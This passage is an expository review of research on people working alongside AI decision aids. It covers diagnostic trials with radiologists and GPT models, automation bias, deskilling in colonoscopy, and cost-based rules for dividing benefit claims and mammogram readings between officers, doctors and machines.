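Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI system's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the AI had never seen. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

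The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects cancelled out. The clinical history, by contrast, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' view.

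In this experiment, a statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. The radiologists missed this gain because they gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had read. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI", with some cases going to the AI alone and others to an unaided radiologist. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the result is weak evidence of how newer systems that can discuss a case would perform.

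The best-known trial with a language model is also old by now, having run in late 2023. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

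*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this trial's result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial therefore does not prove that AI fails to help doctors, though people have often cited it as proof. The 92% came from three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a different trial, in which 92 doctors chose how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

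In a more recent trial, doctors who used AI did better than doctors without it but worse than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, up to ten complex kidney cases each. A doctor's answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three. Doctors without AI were correct on 37.2% of cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their final answers were correct on 57.5% of cases. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

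This is a large augmentation but clearly not synergy. In 178 cases, a doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 85 of them (48%). Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. In the benefits office, an officer who accepted 48% of the machine's corrections would reach 88.6% at best, if she never gave up a correct answer. That is well above her own 80% but still below the machine's 90%.

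Before seeing any suggestion, doctors in the trial's AI group were right on 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group that worked without AI. The groups may have differed by chance, or doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers. The group without AI also had no reference sources, which probably makes the benefit of AI look larger than it would in a hospital.

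Other recent trials had similar results. Bentegeac and colleagues cite one by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI. Doctors were right in 85% of cases with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone was right in 90%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help raised doctors' accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. The evidence increasingly suggests that AI helps doctors diagnose written or simulated cases. But in all three diagnostic trials here that also tested a language model alone, the model did better than the doctors using it.

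### Would teams do better in practice?

Most participants in these experiments had only just started using their tool, so they knew less about its weaknesses than someone who had used it for a year. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that laboratory studies therefore underestimate what human–AI teams can do. They reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded how much chance participants had to learn. The typical study consisted of one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right.

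Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (*g* = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). This is plausible because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, and people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to trust. That may also be why explanations made no difference on average in 2024.

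This is a good objection, but the evidence for it is still limited. The better result is based on 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies deliberately gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about the ten could explain the difference, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

The feedback that the laboratory left out also matters, and real jobs may not provide it. Benefits officers and bail judges get little of it, and only a small minority of the judges achieved synergy even after years of practice.

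Giving people information that the AI lacks does not guarantee synergy either. The clinical history made the radiologists who received it more accurate, but the AI's predictions helped them no more with it than without it. These radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and passed a comprehension test, but longer training may do more. Bentegeac and colleagues point to a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4% with it, against 42.6% for those without it.

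Studies of AI in daily use could answer part of this question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists using an AI system to look for blood clots in real patients' lungs. How they used it changed over time, which a single laboratory session would miss, and continued to differ from one radiologist to another. This suggests that they were exercising judgement and not just accepting or rejecting the system's output. But radiologists can change how they use a tool without making better diagnoses, so this is not yet evidence of synergy.

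Another limitation of the experiments supports the objection. The 2024 analysis included only studies that tested the person and the AI separately on the same task. That excludes work that neither can do alone, such as a claim that requires both a long conversation with a frightened claimant and a search through thousands of payroll records. A team might be most useful for this kind of work, and the averages would not show it.

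### What a gain is worth

Even a team that achieves synergy may not be worth having. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object that synergy is only a comparison of the team with its members. If officers were right on 55% of claims, a machine on 60% and the two together on 65%, the team would have synergy but still get more than a third of claims wrong.

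An office can also establish synergy only on past claims whose correct answers it has learned. An officer cannot tell from the result whether to trust the machine on the claim in front of her, and the result may no longer hold once the supplier updates the machine or the staff change.

Ferrario and colleagues also complain that researchers seldom consider how large a gain is or what it takes to achieve it. The officer who reached 92.2% would get 922 of 1,000 claims right, 22 more than the machine alone. To do so, she has to form her own view of every claim, because otherwise she would not know where she and the machine disagree. At ten minutes a claim, that takes about 167 hours, or roughly seven and a half hours for each extra correct decision. The office might well think that worthwhile to save a family's home. But officers might correct more mistakes by spending the same hours phoning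 claimants whose files were incomplete.

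## Why do people stop exercising judgement beside a machine?

An officer can correct a machine's mistakes only if she forms a view of her own, and people who work beside a reliable machine tend to stop forming one. Engineers encountered this problem in power stations and chemical plants long before offices had AI models. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how a better machine can make the person's job harder.

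### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer automates every task he can and leaves the rest to the operator, whether or not those tasks suit a person. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge calls monitoring an automated process "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet the operator must judge whether the computer is working properly. The computer handles more variables than a person can, and faster, so he cannot check its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if his judgement was too poor to run the plant, it may be too poor for that as well.

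Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots in both directions and then cannot tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm has no such time to prepare. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so he needs more skill than he would to run the plant normally.

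In 1983 many of the people watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that later generations would not have those skills. Her final irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on training. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Running it by hand at least kept the operators in practice, in a type of job she calls "very boring but very responsible".

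Much of this also applies to a benefits office. If software decides the routine claims and passes on only the unusual ones, new officers will have to judge unusual claims without having learned what an ordinary one looks like.

Air France Flight 447 is the usual example. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain out of the cockpit. When ice blocked the airspeed probes, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. French investigators blamed the crew's "inappropriate control inputs", among other things, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The inputs included a sharp pull that raised the nose. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The descent into the sea took four and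 a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and all 228 people on board died.

AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that neither co-pilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or with doubtful airspeed readings. Neither called for the procedure for such readings. This fits Bainbridge's worry about later generations better than her point about fading skills, because the co-pilots seem never to have learned this skill. The crash is not an example of poor monitoring, since the autopilot signalled its failure by switching off. Automation was only part of the cause. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes were deficient and had begun modifying them two days before the crash, and the cockpit did not directly display the angle of attack, which would have shown the pilots how close the wings were to stalling.

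### How checking fails

Bainbridge drew on research by Norman Mackworth, who studied in the 1940s why radar operators missed signals. He asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours, and to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge warns that making people keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

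People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even in short sessions. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked participants to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If the same holds for reviewing decisions, reviewers will miss a larger share of a machine's errors as the machine improves.

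Automation bias is a separate problem because it affects people who are paying attention and have contrary evidence in front of them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer that signalled when to act, and they knew it could be wrong while the gauges could not. When the computer failed to flag an event, these students caught it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

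Experts also defer to machines. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was roughly 80% when the suggestions were right but fell to between 20% and 45% when they were wrong. The drop was smaller for experienced radiologists, but it still occurred. In another study they cite, recruiters given a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

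Language models have the same effect. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, to diagnose six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

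A reviewer can also accept advice that fits what she already believes and scrutinise only the rest. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands by asking 904 people to make decisions about teachers' contracts using predicted performance scores. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This happened equally with predictions from an algorithm and from a human expert, so the bias does not seem specific to machines. The researchers did not find the pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal had made officials more careful, but the first result may also have been a fluke.

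### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to stake their bonus on it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They also lost confidence in a model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

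People who have not seen a machine fail often lean the other way. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) measured how far people move towards advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An officer who first puts a claimant's income at $900, sees advice of $1,100 and settles on $1,000 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. When participants guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph, they gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. In similar tests, national-security professionals gave algorithms' advice less weight than amateurs did, which made them less accurate.

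Blind acceptance therefore seems most likely among people who know little about the task or have not yet seen the machine fail, and aversion among experts and people who have just watched it make a mistake. Both errors can occur in one workplace. A manager cannot tell from a low rate of overrides whether the officers are agreeing with a good machine or have stopped checking its output.

People are more willing to use a model if they can change its output a little. In a 2018 follow-up by Dietvorst and his colleagues, about a third of participants chose to use a model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast slightly. This is an easy way to reduce aversion to models, but it doesn't help people who already accept a model's output too readily.

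### Losing effort or losing skill

Someone who does badly after the machine is switched off may have lost the skill or may be making less effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which 168 people answered reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help at first. Nobody had help on the last three problems. Those who had been using AI solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for the others, and the AI group also skipped more problems. Getting help with a few problems is unlikely to damage anyone's ability to read, so the AI group was probably making less effort.

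People who rely on a machine may also fail to learn skills, or forget ones they had. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. Lenharo also reports a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system (without AI) for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

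The best-known evidence of deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a machine, comes from colonoscopy. A specialist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI system marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain dates. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

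The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. But the study compared different patients at different times, and the software was not the only change between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors were also busier.

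Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues add that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and that other measures did not clearly get worse. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI and 0.063 afterwards. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. The centres with the highest rates at the start fell furthest, which would also happen if their starting rates had been high by chance.

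In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when using AI, compared with 28.4% in the first period. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, though the difference could also be chance.

In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but disagreed that it was alarming. They argued that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the ability to spot growths unaided. Three of the study's researchers, replying to this and other letters, called their work "hypothesis-generating".

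Later research has been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp (any growth, including an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

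| | Before AI | AI period, AI on | AI period, AI off | After AI was taken away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI but kept no clear gain afterwards, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors barely changed. For them, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp after AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a loss as large as the 31% estimated in Poland looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things.

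Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish decline may have been a temporary effect that ends when doctors stop using AI. That would make it more like the loss of effort in the reading experiment than the accountants' forgetting. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues matched 4,712 patients at one centre over three years and found no decline in performance in colonoscopies without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The doctors' three additional years of experience could also have hidden some loss of skill.

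It is not yet known whether AI prevents beginners from learning to detect adenomas without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped these endoscopists detect more adenomas while they used it. The review identified the effect on their later unaided work as the priority for future research.

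Some lost skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery. His example is reassuring about backup skills, which are needed only when the machine is missing or fails, but much less so about reviewers, who need their own judgement for every case they check.

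### Remedies and their costs

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers have tested more remedies for careless review than for deskilling, mostly in short experiments.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, people using these designs accepted less bad advice than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced acceptance of bad advice.

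But someone who has committed to an answer may defend it against good advice too. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. In the diagnosis trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did slightly better when they saw the AI's opinion first than when they gave their own first, though the difference could be due to chance. Recording a view first therefore protects correct answers without reliably raising accuracy, and it uses up most of the time the machine might have saved. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

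**Showing advice only on request** was one of the designs that Buçinca and her colleagues tested, and people accepted fewer bad answers with those designs. It takes less time than requiring officers to give their own answer first, since a confident officer can skip the advice. But an officer who is confident and wrong won't ask for the advice that could have corrected the mistake.

An office can test directly for rubber-stamping by adding claims with known errors to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch. Margondai and colleagues recommend this test but cite no trial of it. The closest evidence is a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, in which short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets after these became rare again. People who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, so needless overrides would offset some of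 the gain.

Reviewing 20 planted claims in every 1,000 takes only about three hours and 20 minutes, at ten minutes each. But 20 claims are too few to judge one officer. If she catches 14, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to more than 85%. Bainbridge also warns against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators will stop trusting it. Telling officers which errors were planted, soon after they have dealt with them, should reduce that risk.

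To preserve operators' skills, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, or a simulator if that was impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work with the AI off and to audit performance separately with and without it. No trial among these sources has shown that such practice preserves a doctor's skill. Research on airline pilots cited by Margondai and colleagues suggests practising how to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next, because those skills deteriorated under automation while manual handling held up fairly well.

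People who practise without the machine are less accurate while they do so, if the machine is any good. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, a doctor who did 100 colonoscopies without AI would find adenomas in about eight fewer patients. Doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who found no more with AI than without it, could practise without missing any more adenomas than usual.

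Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In maze tasks, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance if they made the AI's answer easier to check. For a benefits officer, a link to the payslip behind an income figure is probably more useful than a paragraph of justification. Reading the paragraph also takes time, and may make her more confident in the figure even though she hasn't checked it.

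*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the doctor's day. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients and 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rates were steady at 39.4% and 40.9%. AI's benefit disappeared after the third patient, perhaps because doctors tired of its alerts. If other hospitals see the same pattern, doctors could practise without AI late in the day with the least harm to detection.

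The Montreal figures do not come from a trial of shorter lists. A cap is also expensive, because an office that cuts each officer's load from 40 claims a day to 30 needs a third more officers. But the other remedies depend on a cap, since nobody can record a view or open a payslip in 1.2 seconds, the time per refusal that ProPublica reported at Cigna.

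## How should decisions be divided between people and machines?

An office that cannot give every claim ten minutes of an officer's attention has to choose which claims get it. This is an example of function allocation, the engineering term for deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which to machines. The 1951 list of human and machine strengths compares the two on average, so an office that followed it would assign every claim the same way. An office can do better by sorting the claims, but many offices lack the information that the best sorting rules require.

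### By task and by stakes

The simplest rule is to divide the work by type of task. Irons and colleagues report that using automation to gather and analyse information, or to carry out a decision, has tended to bring more benefits and fewer problems than using it to make the decision. Routine tasks also suit full automation better than tasks that people do in many different ways. Under this rule, software in a benefits office would fetch payroll records, work out incomes and send payments, while officers would decide whether a claimant had "good reason" to leave a job.

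Some decisions are narrow enough for a machine to make alone. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar, is visible in photographs of the back of the eye. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a system that reads these photographs with no specialist checking them. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87.2% of those with retinopathy and cleared 90.7% of those without it, which met the trial's targets.

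Canada's directive on automated decisions, as it stood in 2024, divided them by their stakes and reserved those with lasting effects for people. Rules like this are easy to explain and enforce, which matters a lot in a public office. But they treat every claim in a category alike. For example, an officer has to decide a "good reason" claim even when nobody could dispute it, and software calculates an income even when two months of payroll records are missing.

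### By the machine's confidence

A machine that estimates its own chance of error can decline to decide the claims it is unsure about, which computer scientists call a reject option. C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, the machine answers only if the expected harm from a mistake is lower than the harm from declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which declining is a fifth as bad as a mistake, so the machine has to be more than 80% sure to answer.

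Suppose that a wrong decision in the benefits office does £500 of harm and a review costs £20. If reviewers were always right, a claim would be worth reviewing whenever the machine's chance of error was above 4%, because 4% of £500 is £20. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong 20% of the time, the comparison is:

expected cost if a person decides = £20 + (20% × £500) = £120

expected cost if the machine decides = machine's chance of error × £500

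These are equal when the machine's chance of error is 24%, so the office should send a claim to a person only when the chance of error is higher than that. The machine would estimate the chance that a claimant is entitled, refuse the claim if that chance was under 24%, grant it if the chance was over 76%, and pass everything in between to a person.

By the same calculation, if a wrong decision did £5,000 of harm, the threshold would fall from 24% to 20.4%. However high the stakes, it would never fall below 20%, the reviewers' own error rate. High stakes alone don't justify giving a claim to someone who is more likely to get it wrong, but they do justify spending more on the review. At £5,000 a mistake, a second officer or an hour of phone calls that halved the reviewers' error rate would be worth up to £500 a claim.

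Suppose instead that a wrongful refusal does £1,500 of harm and a wrongful grant £250, a ratio of six. The office should then refuse a claim automatically only if the chance of entitlement is below 5.6%, and grant it automatically if the chance is above 36%. At 5.6%, an automatic refusal has an expected cost of £84 (5.6% of £1,500), which equals the expected cost of a review, including reviewers' mistakes in both directions. Under this rule, the office would automatically grant a claim that is only 40% likely to be valid. This follows from treating a wrongful refusal as six times as harmful as a wrongful grant, though it sounds reckless and the law may forbid it.

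A stricter confidence threshold makes the machine more accurate on the claims it keeps, but it keeps fewer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that both extremes are useless. A machine can, for example, reach very high accuracy by answering hardly anything. Its overall accuracy can matter less than how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

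For example, an office might choose between two machines to decide 1,000 claims. The first gets 100 wrong and gives every claim the same confidence score, so the office cannot tell which to review. The second gets 120 wrong, but only ten of those mistakes are among the 700 claims with high confidence scores, and the other 110 are among the 300 with low scores. If people reviewed those 300 claims and got 20% wrong, they would make 60 mistakes, and the total would fall to 70. Mistakes and £6,000 of reviews would then cost the office £41,000 with the second machine, compared with £50,000 for the first machine's mistakes.

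Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same kind of reversal when a person sees the machine's advice and confidence and then decides. Their 110 participants had three seconds to judge which colour of dot was most common in a moving display. This task is very different from deciding claims, but their mathematical model gives the same result under fairly general assumptions. The exception is a person who is only guessing, who should always take the most accurate machine's answer.

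### By who is more likely to be wrong

The 24% rule assumes that reviewers are equally good at every claim. Dropping that assumption can reverse the answer:

| Claim | Machine's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Expected cost, machine | Expected cost, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed claimant with tangled accounts | 30% | 40% | £150 | £220 |
| Reason for leaving the job is missing, but one phone call would settle it | 15% | 2% | £75 | £30 |

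If the office went by the machine's confidence alone, it would assign both claims wrongly. It would send the tangled accounts to a person, because the machine's 30% chance of error is above the threshold, and lose £70 on average. It would leave the other claim with the machine and lose £45. The better rule is to review a claim when the machine's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than four percentage points, because the £20 cost of a review is 4% of £500.

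Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call this approach learning to defer. The machine learns from records of people's decisions as well as from the right answers, and it passes a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. Their example is a skin-cancer program that is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment. If the program passed on every case where its confidence was low, it would send these to a doctor, but it should answer them itself if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. Similarly, if officers were biased against some group of claimants, a less biased machine should send them fewer of that group's claims. Madras and his colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, so their results show that it can work, but not how well it would work with real officers.

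*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* tried the idea on real doctors' readings. In it, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used photographs of diabetic patients' eyes that several doctors had graded separately, and took as correct the grade that a group of doctors reached after discussion. Doctors working alone were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on about 4%. On roughly 5% of the photographs, though, the doctors were less likely to be wrong than the algorithm. Raghu and colleagues trained two further programs to predict the doctors' errors and the algorithm's, and ranked the photographs by the difference:

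triage score = doctors' chance of error − algorithm's chance of error

The algorithm took the photographs with the highest scores and doctors took the rest. The best division cut the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from using the doctors' freed time on the remaining photographs. If a clinic has 1,000 photographs and time for 1,000 readings, and the algorithm takes 800, each of the other 200 can have five doctors' opinions instead of one.

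The 3.5% slightly flatters the method, because it is the best result from trying many divisions on the same photographs. A clinic has to choose its division beforehand. Another finding may be more useful to a cautious clinic: the ranking picked out 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no mistakes at all. Even someone who thinks a machine's mistake far worse than a doctor's could hand those over. (No mistakes in a sample doesn't mean no risk. If the 44% were 440 photographs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.)

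Few offices could currently repeat this study, because it requires the machine's answer, an officer's independent answer and the right answer for the same claims, and offices usually have only the decision that somebody made. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best division is computationally infeasible in general, so real systems have to approximate it. They also point out that deferral leaves each case to either the person or the machine, which gives up any benefit of combining their answers.

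Offices usually run out of staff time before they run out of claims worth reviewing. Suppose reviewing 600 claims would save money, but the officers have time for only 200. The office should rank the claims by expected saving, or by expected saving per minute if review times vary, and review the top 200. If the last claim on that list saves £45, a review must now save at least £45 after covering its £20 cost. If reviewers are wrong 20% of the time, this raises the threshold for review from 24% to 33%.

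### Rationing the second opinion in breast screening

The best-tested rule of this kind sets how many radiologists read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan, which is called double reading, although only about five women in 1,000 have a cancer visible on the scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

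*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist. That works out at 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, a 45% cut, which is close to the 44% the trial measured. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, covering 105,934 women whom the trial had randomly assigned to one method or the other. The table also includes detection rates from an earlier analysis of the same women.

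| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between a clear scan and the next one, so they were the trial's main test of safety. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than under double reading. They narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result supports the claim that the AI method is about as safe as double reading, but does not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

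Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and finding them sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Others may never have caused harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

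The radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks on the scans, so the improvement can't be attributed to the sorting rule alone. Because a radiologist read every scan, the trial is good evidence for limiting second opinions to some scans, but it provides no evidence for letting a machine clear women by itself. Detection also rose with AI in ordinary screening elsewhere, from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in Germany, but neither study assigned women at random.

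Other trials use the software differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan with a high AI score went to a joint discussion, even if both had passed it. This saves no reading time, but it keeps the radiologists' readings independent of the AI's result. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on a trial that used AI to decide who should get a scarce extra test, an MRI scan. Among women with a clear mammogram but a high AI risk score, the rate of "early detection failure" in those who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate in those who did not.

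England is now going further with a breast cancer screening trial in which software will replace the second human reader of mammograms at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The trial will include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

### When there is no time for a review

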